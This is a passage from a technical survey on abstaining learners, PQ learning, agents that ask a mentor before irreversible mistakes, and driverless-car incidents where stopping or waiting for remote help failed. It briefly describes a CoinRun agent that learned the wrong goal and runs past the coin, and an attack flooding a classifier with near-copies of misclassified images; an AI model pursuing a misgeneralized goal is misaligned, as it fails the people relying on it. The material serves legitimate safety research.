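With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the abstaining learner answers at least 93% of inputs. A learner that always answers, using any hypothesis that fits the examples, would be wrong on at most about 0.1%. By these bounds, the abstaining learner is worth using if an error is at least 70 times as bad as an abstention.

No other rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs, because where two surviving hypotheses disagree, either might be true. For infinite sets of hypotheses, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which inputs lie along two facing arcs and a straight line separates positive from negative. However many examples the learner has, a slightly different line that still fits them could cut off any new point between them, so the learner abstains on everything. They also show that coverage is much better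 for easier distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) extended the approach to noisy labels. Their learner matches the best hypothesis on the inputs it answers, and under certain conditions it rejects a smaller share of inputs as it gets more data. The exact method is too hard to compute, so they used an approximation.

Neural networks can instead learn when to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) gave a network one output that predicts the class and another that determines whether the network answers. The training loss is the average loss on answered images plus 32 times the squared shortfall from a target coverage. If the target is 70% and the network answers 60%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. A third output is trained to classify every image, because the network would otherwise concentrate on a subset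 of images before it had learned useful features. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 6.79% at full coverage and 0.32% at 70% coverage. Using a threshold on an ordinary network's confidence gave an error rate of 0.42% at 70% coverage.

SelectiveNet has no guarantee on inputs from a new distribution. The version-space rule still makes no errors under covariate shift, because the true hypothesis is still among those that must agree, but it may abstain on nearly everything. Allowing a small error rate makes it possible to abstain less often.

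### Labeled training data and unlabeled test data

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that one fixed function from a known set gives the right answers for both the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which can otherwise differ in any way. In this setting, called PQ learning, the learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled examples from Q. It must rarely abstain on inputs from P and rarely give a wrong answer on inputs from Q.

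The guarantee limits abstentions on P rather than on Q, where the learner will be used, because if Q has nothing in common with P, abstaining on all of it may be the only safe choice. The guarantee carries over to Q to the extent that the distributions overlap. If 90% of Q matches P, the abstention rate on Q is at most 10 percentage points higher than on P.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

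1. Fit a classifier h to the training labels.
2. Find a rival hypothesis that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the test inputs that the learner would still answer.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of all the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever they disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose a machine is safe to run except possibly in one band of temperatures, which could be anywhere. It was safe in all ten training examples, at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 degrees. The unlabeled test temperatures are 12, 33, 34, 36, 38, 47, 55, 72, 75 and 78. The simplest classifier that fits the training data is "always safe", and ε is 0.2.

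In the first round, the best rival is "unsafe from 31 to 39", which disagrees with "always safe" on four of the ten test inputs, so the learner will abstain between 31 and 39 degrees. A band from 31 to 49 would cover five test inputs, but also the training example at 40, which was safe. In the second round, "unsafe from 71 to 79" disagrees on three test inputs, so the learner will abstain there too. In the third round, no rival disagrees on more than one of the remaining inputs. One in ten is below ε, so Rejectron stops. It classifies 12, 47 and 55 as safe and abstains on the other seven.

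The dangerous band can't contain a training temperature, so it lies between two neighboring ones or beyond the ends. It contains at most one of the three temperatures that the learner answers. If it runs from 45 to 49, the learner is wrong about 47. The version-space rule would avoid that error, but only by abstaining at every new temperature, since a narrow enough band could contain any of them.

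The general argument is similar. The true function is itself a possible rival, and it disagrees with h wherever h is wrong. Rejectron therefore could not have stopped if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs it answers. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which keeps the rejected region fairly simple. If such a region contains none of many training examples, it will rarely contain a new input from P. Ten examples are too few for this, and the learner above abstains on nearly a fifth of the range from 10 to 100. With 1,000 examples, the gaps would be much narrower.

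### The bound in numbers

With n examples of each kind and a set of hypotheses with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues define

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and run Rejectron with ε = ε*. With probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on at most a fraction ε* of inputs from P and answers at most a fraction 2ε* of inputs from Q wrongly. The table uses δ = 0.05. Bands of temperature have a VC dimension of 2, and linear classifiers with 999 features have one of 1,000.

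| VC dimension | Examples of each kind | Abstentions on P, at most | Wrong answers on Q, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 13% | 26% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 34% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 3.9% | 7.8% |

Large neural networks typically have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound guarantees nothing for them at realistic amounts of data. Better analysis can't improve it much in the worst case, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of hypotheses no PQ learner can do better than about √(d/n). At that rate, halving the error takes four times as much data. In ordinary learning, error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to d/n.

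The error rate is also a share of all test inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. If the learner answers only 3% of the test inputs, a bound of 3.1% allows every answer to be wrong.

The true function may lie slightly outside the set of hypotheses. If the best hypothesis is wrong on a fraction η of both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that the abstention rate on P and the error rate on Q will both be below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

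### Why the learner needs the test inputs

In the temperature example, a learner without the test inputs wouldn't know which gaps matter. Like an OOD detector that has only familiar examples, it would have to abstain in all of them or risk answering inside the dangerous band.

Someone who wants to cause errors can exploit a fixed rule for abstaining by finding one input that the classifier answers wrongly and submitting it repeatedly. Rejectron decides where to abstain after the test inputs arrive, so it can detect the repetition. A version of its guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the classifier h and the algorithm and can choose any test inputs.

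Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwriting. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary lowercase letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. The rest of the second was thousands of near-copies of a few images that a classifier had got wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals. On the set with near-copies, it rejected only 24% of the images and had a reported error rate of 77%. A simplified relative of Rejectron, which trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejects those that clearly come from the test set, did well on both. But thousands of copies of the same few images are easy to spot, and a careful attacker would presumably vary them more.

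Unlabeled inputs are often available when a system classifies a batch of images, or when its operators can review its answers at the end of the day. But an agent facing a situation for the first time has no such batch.

### The computational cost of abstaining well

To find a rival, Rejectron must find the hypothesis with the fewest errors on an arbitrarily labeled data set, which is NP-hard even for some very simple sets of hypotheses. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a weaker tool, a "reliable" learner, is enough. Such a learner almost entirely avoids one kind of error, such as false positives, and makes as few errors of the other kind as it can.

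Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs by the label that h gives them, then trains such learners to separate test inputs from training inputs within each slice. They give a small example of why the division is needed. The training inputs are two opposite points on a circle, u and −u, and the test inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v. Each hypothesis is a line through the center, with one side positive. The learner should abstain on v and −v, because the labels of u and −u don't determine theirs. But opposite points always fall on opposite sides of such a line, so no such line separates the new pair from the old one. After the division, each slice contains one old point and one new one, which a line can separate.

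Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. Conjunctions, rules such as "fever and cough and rash", are easy to learn without shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would therefore also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Whether DNFs can be learned efficiently is an open problem, and many researchers believe they can't.

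Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS) uses a cruder kind of abstention than PQ learning. The learner either accepts the whole test set and classifies it accurately, or rejects the whole set, and it must accept if the training and test distributions are the same. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that TDS learning is no easier than PQ learning when the training distribution can be anything, because any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner.

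Their proof uses the fact that a TDS learner that rejects has detected a difference between the two distributions. If the learner uses m test inputs, replacing m training inputs with test inputs one at a time must change its decision at some point, so at least one replacement gives weak evidence about which distribution a single input came from. The method combines many pieces of weak evidence like this to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs, uses the TDS learner's classifier in regions where that learner accepts, and can give any label in regions with almost no test inputs. As a result, TDS learning of linear classifiers is hard too.

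There are two known ways to avoid this hardness. One is to let the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can then efficiently PQ learn linear classifiers for any training distribution. Their learner locates the boundary accurately and answers only inputs far enough from it. It then transforms the remaining inputs to move more of them away from the boundary, and repeats the process.

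The other is to assume that the training distribution is a known, well-behaved one, such as a bell curve. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ algorithms of this kind, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues made them much faster in 2026. For DNF formulas of size s over d variables, the running time fell from roughly d^√s to roughly d^((log s)²), ignoring constants in the exponent. Their method, Iterative Chow Filtering, fits a classifier and then examines the inputs that the classifier labels the same way. It searches for a polynomial that is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, abstains where the polynomial is largest, and repeats. But nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs or of the situations an agent meets.

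### Acting over many steps

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert over a sequence of actions. The agent has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the expert's situations in a test environment, where the same actions may have different effects. For a self-driving car, the training recordings might come from a fleet with sensors on the steering wheel and pedals, and the test recordings from public dashcam footage in another city.

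The result is a selective policy, an ordinary policy joined to a stopping time. A stopping time is a rule that decides before each action, from what has happened so far, whether to stop. It should have two properties:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the agent stops early in at most a fraction ε of runs.
- **Soundness:** in the test environment, the agent's average cost before it stops is at most ε more than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

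The obvious way to apply Rejectron to a task with H steps is to run it separately for each step, which takes H² times as much data as a single step. The chances of error add up over the steps, so the error at each step must be about H times smaller than the total allowed, and halving Rejectron's error takes four times as much data. A task with 100 steps would need 10,000 times as many recordings as a task with one.

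This is wasteful because only the agent's first departure from the expert matters. Until then, both have taken the same actions, so the expert's recordings show the kinds of situations the agent will meet. SeqRejectron uses this fact. It keeps all the policies that match every action in the training recordings, then picks one as the base policy and a few others as validators. The agent follows the base policy and stops at the first situation where any validator would act differently.

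Suppose that on an icy road the base policy would first depart from the expert at step 40, and three validators would first disagree with the base policy at steps 32, 55 and 70. The agent stops at step 32, before the base policy departs from the expert. It would have stopped too late only if all three validators had first disagreed after step 40. The hard part is choosing validators without knowing what the expert would do.

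If the expert's policy were a random draw from some known distribution over the remaining policies, the designer could draw K validators from the same distribution. Because all K + 1 policies would come from the same distribution, each would be equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy on any given recording. The chance that the expert comes strictly first would be at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, that is at most 5%, regardless of how long the task is or how many policies and situations there are.

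In reality the expert is fixed and unknown. Goel and colleagues treat the choice of validators as a game against an opponent who picks the expert. The designer has a good reply to every distribution over experts, so by the minimax theorem there is a single distribution over sets of validators that works against every expert. The algorithm approximates this distribution by playing the game repeatedly, with the opponent giving more and more weight to policies that the current validators fail to catch. The final policy combines several sets of validators drawn this way to make a failure unlikely.

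### How much data SeqRejectron needs

For experts that always act the same way in the same situation, the number of recordings needed grows with 1/ε², as for Rejectron, and with the logarithm of the number of policies. With a million possible policies and a million recordings from each environment, the paper's formula gives a 95% probability that the agent stops in at most 1.6% of training runs and that its regret in the test environment is at most 6.8% of the highest possible cost of a run. These bounds hold for tasks of any length, though a policy class with a separate rule for every step usually contains many more policies.

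When the expert acts partly at random, SeqRejectron needs a different stopping rule, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. It then adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the policies at each step and stops when the total passes a threshold. If one policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.6, the distance is 1 − √(0.5 × 0.6) − √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.005. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent stops after 20 such steps.

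The table gives the growth in recordings as the permitted error ε shrinks, ignoring logarithms and other constants.

| Expert | Recordings with actions | Recordings without actions |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, in the policy class | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Random, in the policy class | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Deterministic, near the policy class | 1/ε⁵, with a limit on how small ε can be | 1/ε³, with the same limit |

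Halving the error for a random expert takes 32 times as many recordings with actions. A better rate may be possible, since Goel and colleagues prove only that reaching error ε requires at least 1/ε³ recordings, even for a one-step task.

They tried the idea in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with 30 recordings from a windless environment and 30 from a windy one. They replaced the method's game with a shortcut that picks three validators which fit the training data but differ most from the base policy on the windy recordings. With a suitable threshold, the agent rarely stopped in calm conditions and stopped much more often in wind. Adding more validators soon made little difference. The stopping rule can therefore work on a small problem, but the proof doesn't cover the shortcut. Nobody yet has an efficient way to run the full method for random experts.

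### What the guarantee assumes

The agent needs recordings of someone competent acting in the new environment. This is realistic for driving in another city, but much less so for a software failure nobody has seen before. The guarantee also covers only the environment in the recordings, so a car prepared with footage of rain has no guarantee in snow.

The expert's policy has to be in a known class or close to it. Goel and colleagues measure closeness by Δ, the chance that even the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in a run. The error they can guarantee is then no smaller than roughly √Δ. If the best policy departs from the expert with a probability of 0.1% at each step, then over 100 steps Δ is about 10% and √Δ is about 0.3. The bound therefore still depends on the length of the task through Δ, even though SeqRejectron removed the explicit dependence.

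Completeness limits how often the agent stops in the training environment but not elsewhere. In a very different test environment, the agent may stop at the first step every time, and it would then be sound but useless there.

The most important assumption for safety is that stopping carries no penalty. Soundness counts penalties only until the agent stops, so a car that brakes to a halt in a live traffic lane incurs no more, whatever happens next. Goel and colleagues describe a car that "safely pulls over", but pulling over takes a series of actions in the unfamiliar conditions that made the agent stop. They also analyze a version in which the expert takes over and penalties count until the end of the task. This version penalizes an agent that gets into a hopeless position before it hands over, but it still assumes that an expert is always present and can take control at once.

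## Agents that ask a mentor before an irreversible mistake

SeqRejectron needs recordings of an expert in the new environment before the agent starts work there. Without them, the agent has to learn while it acts. This is usually studied as online learning, in which the learner receives one input at a time, chooses an action and then sees the right one. A good online learner keeps its average regret per step close to zero over a long run, but that goal makes sense only if later successes can make up for earlier mistakes. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is wrong 0.1% of the time. If each mistake has a 1% chance of destroying the system, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

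Like a cautious KWIK agent, a learner in this position must get its answers from a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do in the current situation.

### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step of their model, the agent receives an input x and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor and does what the mentor would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. With payoffs of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, for example, that chance is about 0.97.

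Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through a run safely minus the agent's. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

The goal is for both the total regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. Ordinary online learning requires only the average regret per step to approach zero. Total regret can shrink here because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful in a longer run.

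Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of an irreversible mistake at each step has a 37% chance of completing a million steps without one, and an agent with zero regret would do no better.

### Local generalization

The agent also needs some reason to think that the mentor's answer for one input applies to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, there is some number L such that for all inputs x and x′

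|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Suppose L is 0.5 and two inputs are 0.02 apart. If the agent copies the mentor's action from one input to the other, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most 1 percentage point.

Under this assumption, an action the mentor takes on one input can't be much worse than the mentor's own choice on a very similar input. For example, if braking is perfectly safe on some input and accelerating is certain to be fatal, every input on which the mentor accelerates must be at least 1/L away. Without an assumption like this, any departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake, as a KWIK learner must.

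The local generalization assumption can hold or fail depending on how the designer represents the inputs. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a representation that records size as a single number, but it could still hold for one that places the two X-rays far apart.

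The agent needs to know only the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant earlier one, not L or the representation. This distance is much like an OOD detection score. It is still hard to get, since the airplane, cat and truck classifier placed dogs among the cats.

### Why a mentor and similar inputs are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent can't always be both safe and self-sufficient, even with local generalization. For any algorithm that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

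The construction has two actions, and its inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. It divides this range into equal sections, and a coin flip for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to its lowest value in the middle, as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the sections are independent, and asking the mentor in one reveals nothing about the next.

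Suppose L is 1 and there are a million steps and 10,000 sections. A wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections. It guesses in the other 9,000 and gets about half wrong, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. The expected number of catastrophes would be about 11 if the run could continue after each one, so the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 75,000.

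There must be many more sections than questions, but many fewer sections than steps. With a million sections, the wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent could choose it every time and still have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When to ask

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be as complicated as 10,000 coin flips. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. This holds in either of two cases:

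- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs aren't too concentrated. For example, a region that makes up 1% of the input space might never have more than a 10% chance of containing the next input.

Rules of the form "wait below some number and go above it" have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite if the number can be any fraction, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs closer to the boundary.

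At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random from a finite set that approximates the class, favoring policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. The policy proposes an action.
2. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. It finds the nearest stored input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the example.
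4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

A delivery robot might decide whether to cross a road from the number of seconds until the next car arrives. Suppose the mentor crossed at 9 seconds and waited at 4, and the distance limit is 1 second. When the robot's policy proposes crossing, the robot crosses without asking only if the mentor crossed at a time within 1 second of the current one. At 8.5 seconds, it crosses. At 6 seconds, it asks, because the nearest example of crossing is 3 seconds away. It also asks at 4.5 seconds, because the mentor waited at 4. An ordinary OOD detector would classify 4.5 seconds as familiar, since a stored input is only half a second away, and would let the robot cross.

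The agent needs both the distance rule, which limits the harm from each mistake, and the learned policy, which limits the number of mistakes. With a limit of 0.0001 and L = 1, each mistake has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but a million such mistakes could make one almost certain. If the learned policy makes only 100 mistakes, the total risk is at most about 1%.

### What the bounds mean in practice

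The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions of the input. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions in T steps, and its regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table gives the results for a million steps with L = 1.

| Dimensions | Distance limit | Mistakes | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 100,000 |
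| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 52% | 720,000 |

The mentor handles a tenth of the steps in one dimension and nearly three quarters of them in ten. Even with that much help, the guarantee allows the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to be about 50 percentage points lower than the mentor's. Covering a ten-dimensional space with examples takes so many questions that the algorithm must use a large distance limit, which makes each mistake much more dangerous.

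In high dimensions, a longer run reduces both questions and regret very slowly. By the formulas, getting the share of questions down to 10% and the regret down to 1% takes a million steps in one dimension but 10^42 in ten. Even in one dimension, a car that makes ten decisions a second would need 28 hours to take those million steps, and its mentor would have to answer an average of one question per second.

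These are worst-case bounds, so an agent could need far fewer questions if its inputs cluster in a small part of the space. The method looks most promising for decisions that depend on a few measurements, such as choosing a drug dose, or for problems that already have a low-dimensional representation. Computation is another obstacle, because even in the table's one-dimensional case, the algorithm can have to keep weights for up to 170 billion policies when the policy class has a VC dimension of 2.

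In one dimension, about 100,000 of the questions are random checks from step 2, which train the policy, and only about 10,000 come from the distance rule, which responds to unfamiliar inputs. The follow-up uses a learner that needs fewer checks, and its bound on questions is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, that is about 31,600 questions in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. The regret at these settings is slightly higher, at 3% in one dimension and 53% in ten. With different settings, the follow-up's formulas allow a regret of 1% in one dimension with about 20,000 questions, but no settings keep both the regret and the number of questions low in ten dimensions.

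### Environments with rewards and no way back

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could do nothing forever. The follow-up adds rewards and lets each action affect later situations, possibly permanently. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low one. The agent can't tell which action is which until it tries one, and then it can't reverse the choice.

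Earlier theory mostly avoided the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some work assumes that the agent is reset regularly or that it can reach every situation from every other. Other work compares the agent only with the best it could still do after its past mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly because all its actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the difference in reward counts against the agent at every later step.

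The same algorithm provably still works without any changes. Its total regret in reward is at most T + 1 times a bound on its regret in the catastrophe model, with that regret measured here as a sum of payoff differences instead of a difference of products. In one dimension, the agent loses at most about 3% of the highest possible reward over a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

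The proof splits the loss into two parts. One comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situations, and the other from ending up in worse situations. The proof can bound the second part because the algorithm never sees any payoffs, so the algorithm's guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function represents the chance of staying in situations that the mentor would have reached. An agent that stayed parked when the mentor would have driven on would score poorly on that function.

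Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation only slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next situations. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs perfect measurements of the distance between situations, a known policy class and a mentor who is always available. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, and that agents might also learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people do from food poisoning.

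### A pessimistic Bayesian agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses a list of possible world models rather than distances. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

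Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 7% and 2%, and many unlikely ones share the last 1%. The agent can take a shortcut or its usual route, with these values:

| | Model A (90%) | Model B (7%) | Model C (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Usual route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only model A and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it also considers model B, under which the shortcut is worth only 0.1, so it takes the usual route. With β = 0.98, it considers all three models, and it defers to the mentor because every option is worth 0 in the worst case. It also defers, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan.

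Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns ½, and the agent learns to prefer the better one. The follow-up by Plaut and colleagues discusses an algorithm by Kosoy (2019) that can approach the best possible reward if the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. But the algorithm assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses.

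The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, imagine a "twin" of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can separate the two models before the event. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin among the models it considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers. The chance that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most

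(1 − β) ÷ (prior probability of the twin)

This approach is attractive because the designer never has to describe the event or even think of it. But if the twin has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.999999. The same argument applies to harmless new events, so an agent this pessimistic would also leave many of those to the mentor. And once the mentor has caused an event, even by accident, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing it again.

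The result assumes that the agent's prior gives some probability to the true world and the mentor's true policy, much like Taylor's grain of truth. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every model a computer could run, but then nobody can compute the agent's decisions. They also prove that the rate at which the agent asks questions eventually falls to zero, but they don't bound how many it asks in a million steps.

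The two approaches therefore require different things from the designer. To be careful on its first icy road, a Bayesian agent needs a model with slippery roads that is probable enough to affect its decisions, while an agent that relies on distances needs a representation in which an icy road is far from a dry one. If the designer has not provided this, either agent may drive on as usual.

### Asking for help too late in CoinRun

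In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect and avoid states they can't recover from without help, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. An agent that is already trained would need some other signal that it should ask.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for such a signal in CoinRun, a video game where the player runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had used the game to show how an agent can learn the wrong goal. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level. If the coin is then placed somewhere else, the trained agent often runs past it to the end. It plays competently, but it has learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

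Trinh and colleagues let such an agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with coins in random places. They tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels. In one group of methods, the agent asked whenever its confidence in its next move fell below a threshold based on its confidence on ordinary levels. When the threshold was set so that the agent would ask on 20% of moves on ordinary levels, it asked on about 20% of steps in the test.

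All five measures of confidence improved the agent's results, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked the mentor after it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, which was the actual difference from training.

The researchers then tried an OOD detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and treats observations farther from that point as stranger. It was barely better than confidence when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels, but it did better when applied to the agent's internal features. However, an agent that asked at random did about as well as the detector, and significantly better than the agents that used confidence.

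Random questions probably helped because they came throughout the level, so the expert could steer the agent before it passed the coin. A few good moves early in a CoinRun level can change its course, which limits how much this result supports random asking in general. If a single step were fatal, an agent that asked on a random 20% of steps would still take the fatal action 80% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules on the test levels, with the expert available, to see how much better such a rule could be. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert alone. The rule given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

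Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin, since going right was enough to earn the reward in training. The evidence is indirect, because a rule can ignore information that the features contain. A direct test would try to predict the coin's position from the features. But the explanation fits the results, and the dogs and cats example has the same problem. This problem would also make the distance rule fail. If two situations have nearly the same features but the mentor's action in one is wrong in the other, local generalization doesn't hold for any reasonable L, and the agent has no reason to ask.

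### YRC-Bench

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench. Three are simple grid worlds, 11 are video games and five involve a simulated robot arm. At every step, the agent can hand control to an expert or take it back. The agent has no access to the expert during training, and the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

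The score subtracts a penalty for every step the expert takes. This penalty ranges from zero to the expert's average points per step, which is 0.1 if the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps. With a penalty of half that average, 20 steps of help reduce the score by 1 point. With a penalty equal to the full average, an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. The final score combines the results for a range of penalties.

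An agent that asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold can't test different thresholds with an expert it hasn't met. Danesh and colleagues instead simulated the situation by training a weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks and using the fully trained agent as its expert. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. To make the simulation realistic, they had to know roughly how badly the real agent would do on the test tasks, and they left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weaker agent.

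The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 asking rules. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence-based methods did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but Deep SVDD was the only OOD detector tested.

Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks made little difference in most environments, so poor thresholds weren't the main problem. But rules trained on the test tasks with the real expert did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. Among these rules, those that used the raw observations usually beat those that used only the agent's internal features or its confidence, as in CoinRun. So an agent trained only to do its task alone may not develop a usable signal of when it needs help, and a better threshold can't supply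 one.

The benchmark leaves out much of what makes asking for help hard in practice. Its experts are programs that respond at once, each step of help carries the same penalty whenever it comes, and a failed game ends before the next begins. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found a similar weakness in coding agents that must notice missing information, but also reported that reinforcement learning can correct it.

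## Two driverless-car incidents in which the cautious action failed

Theories of agents that stop or ask a mentor usually assume that stopping does no harm or that the mentor answers at once. Both assumptions have failed in San Francisco. In December 2025, driverless taxis waiting for help blocked traffic, including an ambulance. In October 2023, a driverless car dragged an injured woman along the road while pulling over after a collision.

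### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote staff that it can go, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff answer requests from the cars but don't drive them or watch them continuously, and that the driving software can reject their advice. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked well in smaller outages.

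They also worked for the first few hours of this one. The first lights went dark around noon, but the number of requests didn't rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. Replies then slowed, and some cars waited at intersections while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or sending them back to depots.

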